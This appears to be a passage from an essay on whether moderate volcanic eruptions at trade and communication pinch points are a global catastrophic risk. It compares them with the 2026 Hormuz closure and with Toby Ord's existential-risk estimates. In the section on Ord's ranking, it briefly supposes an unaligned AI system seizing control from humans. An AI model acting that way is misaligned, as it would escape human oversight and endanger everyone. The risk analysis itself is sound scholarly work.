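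The Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, has been a harder test. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran blocked almost all traffic. Average daily crossings fell from 129 in February to 6 in March, according to Trans.INFO's *Hormuz standstill could slash global trade growth from 4.7% to 1.5%* (2026). At the start of July, Arab News' *Strait of Hormuz reopens* (2026) reported that the strait was opening again after more than 100 days. But tanker traffic was still down 90% six months into the war, according to Hilotin's *Six months into the Iran war, Hormuz is still a chokepoint* (2026). Traffic had recovered by October, but on 3 December EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) described another collapse, though its count misses ships that turn off their tracking signals.

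The disruption in the Strait of Hormuz affected most of the world. Exports of liquefied natural gas through the strait fell by 95%, and fertiliser exports also dropped sharply, according to UN News' *Strait of Hormuz disruption hits energy, fertilizer and industrial trade* (2026). UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, expected growth in world goods trade to slow from 4.7% in 2025 to between 1.5% and 2.5% in 2026 (*Hormuz disruption deepens global economic strain across trade, prices and finance*, 2026).

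Even so, world output kept growing. RTÉ (2026) reported that the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) said in April that the fund would have forecast growth of 3.4% for 2026 without the war. It forecast 3.1% instead, and gave the same figure in October, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The difference is worth very roughly US$350 billion. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, cut its forecast by more, from 3.4% to 2.8%.

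These figures overstate the effect of the closure alone because they cover the whole war, including damage to energy plants. However, strong investment in artificial intelligence supported growth in the same year and may have hidden some of the loss. Even so, months of severe disruption at a passage with no sea detour reduced world output by around half a per cent. The Malacca and Luzon straits both have fairly short detours, and ash would probably not keep ships away for months.

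### The trillion-dollar scenarios

Mani and colleagues take their largest loss estimates from a study by the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, a different centre from CSER. They quote US$2.51 trillion over five years for a VEI 6 eruption at Merapi and US$7.63 trillion for one at Mount Rainier. Both figures measure how much less the world economy would produce than it would have without the eruption.

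The original study, Mahalingam, Coburn and colleagues (2018), *Impacts of Severe Natural Catastrophes on Financial Markets*, gives a matching figure of US$7.6 trillion for Rainier, but the Indonesian volcano it modelled was Marapi, in West Sumatra, not Merapi, in Central Java. Mahalingam's 2017 slides, *Can Natural Catastrophes Impact Financial Markets?*, also name Marapi. Marapi is only about 400 kilometres from Singapore, a third of Merapi's distance, so the correction makes it more plausible that ash would close the region's airspace. However, the study mistakenly gives Marapi the history of Tambora, saying that it last erupted in 1815 and changed the world's climate.

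A more important discrepancy concerns the cause of the losses. Mani and colleagues write that the Indonesian figure covers only disrupted air routes. In the original, both eruptions also cool the planet and lead to three years of abnormal climate, with global food shortages and soaring inflation. At least part of the damage therefore comes through the traditional mechanism, in which sulphur cools the climate and crops fail, and the size of the eruption matters to that mechanism. This makes the two most impressive numbers in the Comment poor evidence for VEI-GCR asymmetry.

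The losses also look smaller beside the world economy. World output was about US$81 trillion in 2017, or US$405 trillion over five years at a constant level:

- Marapi: 2.51 ÷ 405 = 0.6% of five years' output
- Rainier: 7.63 ÷ 405 = 1.9% of five years' output

Allowing for economic growth would make both shares slightly smaller. Mahalingam and colleagues conclude that none of their six scenarios, which also include earthquakes and hurricanes, would cause a global recession on its own, although some come close. For comparison, the COVID-19 pandemic reduced world output by about 3% in 2020. A loss of 1.9% for five years would still be very bad, and in the Rainier scenario American stock prices fall by 20%. But most of the scenarios have return periods of more than a thousand years.

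### Two definitions of catastrophe

Under a definition that requires only serious damage to human welfare on a global scale, the Hormuz crisis could reasonably count as a global catastrophe. It raised energy and food prices in many countries, and UNCTAD expects the poorest economies to take longest to recover. The crisis is good evidence that disruption at a single pinch point can harm people worldwide, but it is doubtful that a moderate eruption could cause disruption on that scale. Hormuz stayed dangerous because people kept attacking ships, whereas ash settles and crews can clear a harbour. The Suez Canal also has no locks that a tsunami could break.

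Jehn and colleagues write that global catastrophe most commonly means the death of at least 10% of the world's population within months or years. Today that would be more than 800 million people. No recorded cable break or closure of a shipping route has come anywhere near that toll, and neither do the Cambridge scenarios. A failure of trade would probably have to cause famine in many countries at once to kill so many people. One possible cause is a fertiliser shortage, which would reduce harvests far from the closed strait if it lasted long enough. Mani and colleagues do not discuss fertiliser in the Comment, and they never claim that a moderate eruption would kill a tenth of humanity.

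Mani and seven colleagues wrote the Jehn review, so it is the best guide to how the argument has developed. The review keeps the idea of pinch points, warning that a low or moderate eruption at one of them could "cripple global trade and communications", and compares this to a war that blocks the Strait of Hormuz. It names South-East Asia, the Mediterranean and the Pacific Northwest as the regions in most danger. Yet it also states that the direct effects of eruptions, such as ash, lahars and tsunamis, are most relevant for volcanoes capable of VEI 7 or 8, even though these same effects are supposed to make moderate eruptions dangerous.

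The two positions are compatible if moderate eruptions are a threat only in a few places and very large ones are a threat almost anywhere. That claim is weaker than Mani's 2021 statement that the more probable scenarios involve smaller eruptions. The review cites the 2021 Comment for the pinch points and offers no new test of them, so it is not independent support. Jehn and colleagues' list of possible causes of a catastrophic loss of infrastructure across a continent or more includes solar storms, cyberattacks, high-altitude nuclear explosions and extremely deadly pandemics, but not volcanoes, which the review classifies as a cause of reduced sunlight.

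### Failures that last or coincide

Mani and colleagues have a good reply to most of this evidence. Nearly all the past cases were single shocks, and most were short. Other cables and routes and existing stocks made up for the losses, so these cases are weak evidence about what would happen if several pinch points failed together or one failed for years.

Several disasters at once could exhaust the resources that limit the damage from one. The Luzon cable repairs took 40% of the world's repair fleet, so two more disasters of that size in the same weeks would have left too few ships. Verschuur and colleagues found that 40% of the cyclones that close a sea passage affect more than one, but they treated closures as separate events in their main estimates and left joint scenarios to later work. *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (后, 2026) reports that the IMF credits rerouted shipping, government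 support and the use of stockpiles with limiting the damage from the Hormuz crisis, and warns that these buffers are finite. Mahalingam and colleagues expect that larger losses, or several disasters in one year, could do disproportionate harm.

Eruptions can also last much longer than a blockage caused by a stranded ship. Soufrière Hills, on Montserrat, began erupting in 1995 and has been active on and off since. The island lost its fibre-optic cable in 1997 and did not get a new one until 2020. Cables can break before an eruption reaches its peak, and they can break again years later when rain washes loose ash into the sea.

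Still, moderate eruptions would rarely hit several pinch points at once. If each of the seven places independently suffered a crippling eruption once a century, which is probably too often, two or more would be hit in the same year only about once in 490 years. An eruption during a war or a financial crisis is much more likely. This happened in September 2026, when Anak Krakatau closed Indonesian airports during the conflict in the Gulf, but the closures were too minor to show how two severe shocks would combine.

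The IMF (2026) provides a rough estimate of the effects of a longer failure at one place. In April 2026 it considered an adverse scenario with further attacks on energy facilities and a longer closure of Hormuz, and put world growth at 2.5%, which would be a painful slowdown but still growth. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for an eruption that closes a pinch point for a year while another major route is already shut. Mani and colleagues would need one to show that their cascade can lead to a global catastrophe.

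## What the argument implies for rankings that put AI first

The best-known ranking of threats to humanity's future is in *The Precipice* (2020) by Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford. Ord puts artificial intelligence first and volcanoes far below it. Mani, Tzachor and Cole mention neither Ord nor AI in their Comment, so any lesson for his ranking is an inference from their argument.

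Ord estimates the chance that each threat causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Some of his figures are:

| Threat | Ord's estimate for the next century |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Unaligned AI roughly means systems whose goals conflict with human ones. Ord mainly has in mind a system that seizes control, but he also discusses misuse and a gradual handover of power. It is unclear whether his 1 in 10 estimate includes those two scenarios, as MichaelA (2020) notes in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*.

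Ord warns that each figure "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", which MichaelA finds surprisingly precise for such a subject. But Ord's figure for AI is 1,000 times his figure for volcanoes. If the AI figure were three times too high and the volcanic figure three times too low, AI would still be about 110 times as dangerous.

In February 2024, Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* reassessed the risks from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI, but not volcanoes. Ord said that none of his risk estimates had changed much, and that developments in AI were mixed. Language models learn a lot about human values from the text they read, and governments had begun to take the danger seriously, but the world's largest companies had started to race each other. He was also somewhat reassured that language models were not inherently agents, meaning systems that act on their own to reach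 a goal. That is less reassuring now that companies have built many agents out of them.

Other views on AI risk vary widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also say that many leading researchers think such outcomes highly unlikely. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects using such forecasts in policy.

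There is also a statistical reason to distrust the top threat in a ranking like Ord's. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, titotal (2026) simulated a researcher who guesses the probabilities of 100 threats and ranks them. About two-thirds of the guesses fell within a factor of 100 of the truth, a spread based on how widely forecasters disagree. Overestimated threats rose to the top, and the median overestimate of the top threat was a factor of 60,000. titotal calls this result highly uncertain, and it depends on the assumed size of the errors. Even so, it challenges Ord's ranking more seriously than anything in the Comment. If his AI figure were more than 1,000 times too high and his volcanic figure about right, volcanoes would rank above AI.

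### How Ord reached the volcanic figure

Ord later explained his working assumption for several risks, including supervolcanic eruptions. He guessed that a collapse of civilisation was about ten times as likely as direct extinction, and that humanity would have a 90% chance of recovering from it. If *d* is the chance of direct extinction, then:

existential risk = *d* + (10*d* × 0.1) = 2*d*

A total of 1 in 10,000 therefore splits into 1 in 20,000 for direct extinction and 1 in 20,000 for a collapse without recovery. The chance of any collapse, including those followed by recovery, would be 1 in 2,000.

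Rougier and colleagues' estimated rate implies about a 1 in 170 chance of a super-eruption in the next century. At that rate, Ord's figures would mean that roughly one super-eruption in 12 causes civilisation to collapse and one in 120 kills everyone. The extinction figure looks too high, since ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that volcanologists doubt a single eruption could cause human extinction. But leaving out direct extinction would only halve Ord's total, a smaller change than his margin of error.

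Mike Cassidy, a volcanologist at the University of Birmingham, points out that Ord's eruption rate of 1 in 8,000 a century applies only to eruptions as large as Toba's, which ejected about 5,000 cubic kilometres. If Ord had counted only these, four out of five would have to destroy humanity's future to produce his risk estimate of 1 in 10,000, so he presumably gave some weight to smaller super-eruptions as well. On the book's errata page, Ord also acknowledges and explains a numerical mistake in the section on supervolcanoes.

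### What humanity's survival so far can prove

Ord's low figures for natural threats rest partly on humanity's long record of surviving them. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, turned this record into a calculation. If the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is a constant μ, the chance of surviving for *t* years is:

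P(survival) = e^(−μ*t*)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly extinction risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the real risk is almost certainly lower. It is probably also below 1 in 87,000, since a yearly risk that high would give a 10% chance of surviving that long. Counting the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared lowers this second limit to 1 in 870,000.

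Only survivors can make this calculation, so their record could make the risk look lower than it is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the effect of this bias with four models of how long a species takes to develop science. In the simplest model, correcting for it raises the 1-in-14,000 limit by no more than about a fifth. The record would provide almost no evidence about the risk only if humans had needed a nearly fixed period of about 200,000 years to develop science. The researchers find this implausible, partly because some African communities made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

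A limit of 1 in 14,000 a year for all natural causes together is about 1 in 140 a century. That is about 70 times Ord's estimate for volcanoes, so it doesn't prove that the volcanic risk is as low as he puts it, but it is well below his estimate of 1 in 10 for AI.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that their limit applies only to risks that have stayed constant or declined. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, argues that many natural risks have grown because civilisation has changed. A moderate solar storm would have done almost no harm for most of human history, but today it could disable power networks. Much the same is true of volcanoes, since an eruption like Eyjafjallajökull's can now ground aircraft.

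Baum also objects that a record of avoiding extinction is little evidence about the risk of collapse. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and the present global version is much younger. He compares the long-term harm of a collapse with that of extinction and calls the ratio *w*. The survival record is strong evidence about the overall long-term risk when *w* is close to zero, but becomes very weak as *w* grows large. Ord's 90% chance of recovery implies a *w* of about 0.1, if a civilisation that recovers loses nothing in the long run. Baum is less confident that survivors would recover, but he does not commit to a value for *w*.

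Mani, Erwin and Johnson (2023), in *Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, likewise argue that natural risks have grown as societies have become more complex. They add that global warming is changing the hazard itself, so that a tropical eruption of Tambora's size could cool the Earth's surface by up to 60% more than in 1815. Yet they say that the critical volcanic risk to humanity centres on eruptions of magnitude 8 or more, which is in tension with the 2021 Comment's focus on moderate eruptions.

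The objection is sound, but it only removes a ceiling on the risk and gives no reason to think the risk is high. The survival record is still useful for judging how much would have to have changed. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 a century for AI is roughly 1 in 1,000 a year. For eruptions to pose an equal risk of extinction, modern conditions would have to have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, or by 870 using the limit for the whole genus. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make the same calculation for natural diseases. There is no such check for collapse. Baum cites the Comment's seven places as a possible source of global catastrophe, but calls the effects deeply uncertain.

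### What moderate eruptions would need to match AI

A moderate eruption could hardly kill everyone directly, so its route to existential catastrophe would have to run through a collapse:

existential risk = (chance of a disabling eruption at a pinch point) × (chance that it leads to collapse) × (chance of no recovery)

The values in this table are purely illustrative.

| Disabling eruption this century | Leads to collapse | No recovery | Existential risk |
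|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000, Ord's figure for supervolcanoes |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000, Ord's figure for nuclear war |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 in 10, Ord's figure for AI |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 in 10, Ord's figure for AI |

If a disabling eruption is certain, a 1 in 100 chance that it causes civilisation to collapse and a 1 in 100 chance that civilisation then never recovers give a risk of 1 in 10,000, which equals Ord's figure for supervolcanoes. Someone who accepts the Comment's argument could therefore reasonably rank moderate eruptions alongside super-eruptions. To equal his figure for AI, the two chances would have to multiply to 1 in 10. With Ord's 90% chance of recovery, that would require every disabling eruption to cause collapse.

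Nothing in the record suggests chances this high. Given the modest global cost of the Hormuz crisis, even a 1 in 100 chance of collapse looks high.

Ord could accept the whole Comment and still rank AI first, because the Comment concerns global catastrophe, not existential risk. Even if moderate eruptions added 1 in 10,000 to existential risk, doubling his figure for volcanoes, AI would still be 500 times as dangerous.

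### Risk factors, and the dispute between Grilo and Cassidy

Ord has said, though, that the individual estimates in his table do not include the threats' role as risk factors. A disaster is a risk factor if it raises existential risk by making other catastrophes more likely or harder to survive. One could measure this effect by comparing total existential risk with and without the disaster.

If an eruption at a pinch point left governments less willing to cooperate on AI safety, and this raised the risk from AI from 10% to 10.1%, the increase would be 1 in 1,000, or ten times Ord's figure for supervolcanoes. But an eruption could also lower the risk from AI if it stopped production at TSMC for a long time, which would slow the supply of AI chips and might give people more time to make AI safe.

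How much weight to give risk factors was the main issue in an online exchange between Cassidy and Vasco Grilo. Grilo (2024), in *Supervolcanoes tail risk has been exaggerated*, put the chance that a supervolcano causes human extinction at about 1 in 30 trillion a year. He multiplied three numbers:

- a yearly chance of 1 in 74,002 for an eruption worse than Toba's, based on the 74,000 years since it happened
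- a 0.25% chance that the eruption cools the world by at least 5°C
- a one-in-a-million chance that such cooling kills everyone

Grilo based the cooling estimate on a 2024 climate study by McGraw and colleagues. They found that larger eruptions produce larger sulphate droplets, which reflect less sunlight per tonne and fall out of the air sooner. Under their preferred assumptions, volcanic cooling is unlikely to exceed 1.5°C however large the eruption. Grilo used their most pessimistic curve, which reaches 5°C.

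The last of the three numbers is the weakest. Grilo based it on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. That gives a yearly extinction rate in ordinary times, which is a poor guide to the chance of extinction after a sudden fall to ice-age temperatures. Even if every eruption that cooled the world by 5°C killed everyone, though, his other two numbers would put the risk at only about 1 in 300,000 a century. That is a thirtieth of Ord's estimate, although Ord's also covers collapse. The conclusion that direct extinction is very unlikely therefore depends much more on the climate study than on the mammal extinction rate.

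Grilo also puts the risk from AI much lower than Ord does, at about 1 in 100,000 a year. By Grilo's figures, AI is still some 300 million times as dangerous as supervolcanoes.

Cassidy agreed that the risk of extinction from volcanoes alone is extremely low. He objected to basing a number on one new study, because scientists understand droplet size poorly and tree rings suggest that the eruption of about 540 CE cooled the northern summer by more than 1.5°C. His larger complaint was that Grilo and Ord assess each threat in isolation. He thinks eruptions will never be the sole cause of extinction, but they could leave societies too weak to survive a later shock. In his view, an eruption's location and the state of the world at the time matter as well as its size, which is close to the Comment's argument.

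Grilo replied that an outcome becomes less likely as it requires more things to go wrong. This is true of any particular combination, such as a super-eruption during a nuclear war, but an eruption could combine with many different troubles, and could cause some of them, so the total probability may be much larger than any one example suggests. His better reply was that other catastrophes have knock-on effects too. Adding risk factors to every entry in a ranking would raise most of the figures and might not change their order. He also noted that the death rate from malnutrition fell by 78% between 1990 and 2019, which is some evidence that the world now copes better with small food shocks.

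Listing threats separately makes it especially hard to see a weakness that several of them share. A war, a solar storm or an eruption could each cut power or block trade, but a list divides that harm among them. Such a list therefore leads readers to undervalue backup cables and other spare capacity. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins make the related point that most of the catastrophes they review are unlikely to wipe out humanity on their own but could trigger one another or coincide.

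### Where extra money does most good

Ord's figures measure the size of each risk, but not how easily people could reduce it or how much others already spend on it, as MichaelA points out. If a programme cut Ord's existential risk from supervolcanoes by a tenth, it would remove a risk of 1 in 100,000. The same money would do as much good on AI if it cut Ord's AI risk by one part in 10,000. That makes AI hard to beat for anyone who cares only about existential risk, but not impossible, because the answer depends on what the next million dollars would buy. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest that limited money may do more good against human-made risks, but they allow that work on natural ones could still be worth its cost.

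The case for spending on volcanoes is stronger if one also counts ordinary deaths and economic losses. Cassidy and Mani made that case in *Nature* in 2022. They put the chance of a magnitude 7 eruption this century at 1 in 6, according to *Risk of volcano catastrophe 'a roll of the dice,' say experts* (2022). Such an eruption could cost trillions of dollars, from which Cassidy calculates an expected loss of more than US$1 billion a year.

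The 1 in 6 estimate comes from sulphur in ice cores, which suggests one such eruption every 625 years. It is at the high end of the estimates. The rate from Rougier and colleagues gives about 1 in 12, and Papale's gives about 1 in 28. Mani, Erwin and Johnson repeat the 1 in 6, but they also give a rate of 1.16 eruptions per thousand years, which implies about 1 in 9. Using the rate from Rougier and colleagues would roughly halve the expected loss, but the loss would still be large.

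The case for preparing for a magnitude 7 eruption does not depend on the Comment's claim about location, because such an eruption is above the moderate range and much of the expected harm would come through the climate. But moderate eruptions could cause similar cooling. Cassidy thinks two VEI 6 eruptions close together in time are more likely than one of VEI 7 and could cool the world by about 2°C, as happened in the sixth century.

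Cassidy and Mani want better monitoring, including a dedicated satellite, because only 27% of eruptions since 1950 had a seismometer near them. They also want research into ways of countering volcanic haze and a search for the sources of past eruptions. Scientists have located the sources of only a handful of the 97 large eruptions of the past 60,000 years. Grilo argues that donors should judge such projects by ordinary cost-benefit analysis and compare them with the best health charities, which he says can save a life for about US$5,000. That is a fair test, but Cassidy gave no cost per life saved when he replied that a threat to billions of livelihoods deserves action whatever the risk of extinction. Governments can compare a project with their other spending, so it could fail Grilo's test and still be a good use of public money.

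Ord's ranking supports one of Cassidy and Mani's complaints, that volcanoes get too little money compared with asteroids. He considers the existential risk from supervolcanic eruptions 100 times as great as that from asteroids and comets combined. NASA's planetary defence office had a budget of around US$150 million a year, according to Mani, Erwin and Johnson, while Mani describes a severe lack of global funding for volcanoes. However, NASA has shown that it can change an asteroid's orbit, whereas money for volcanoes can for now buy only warning and preparation.
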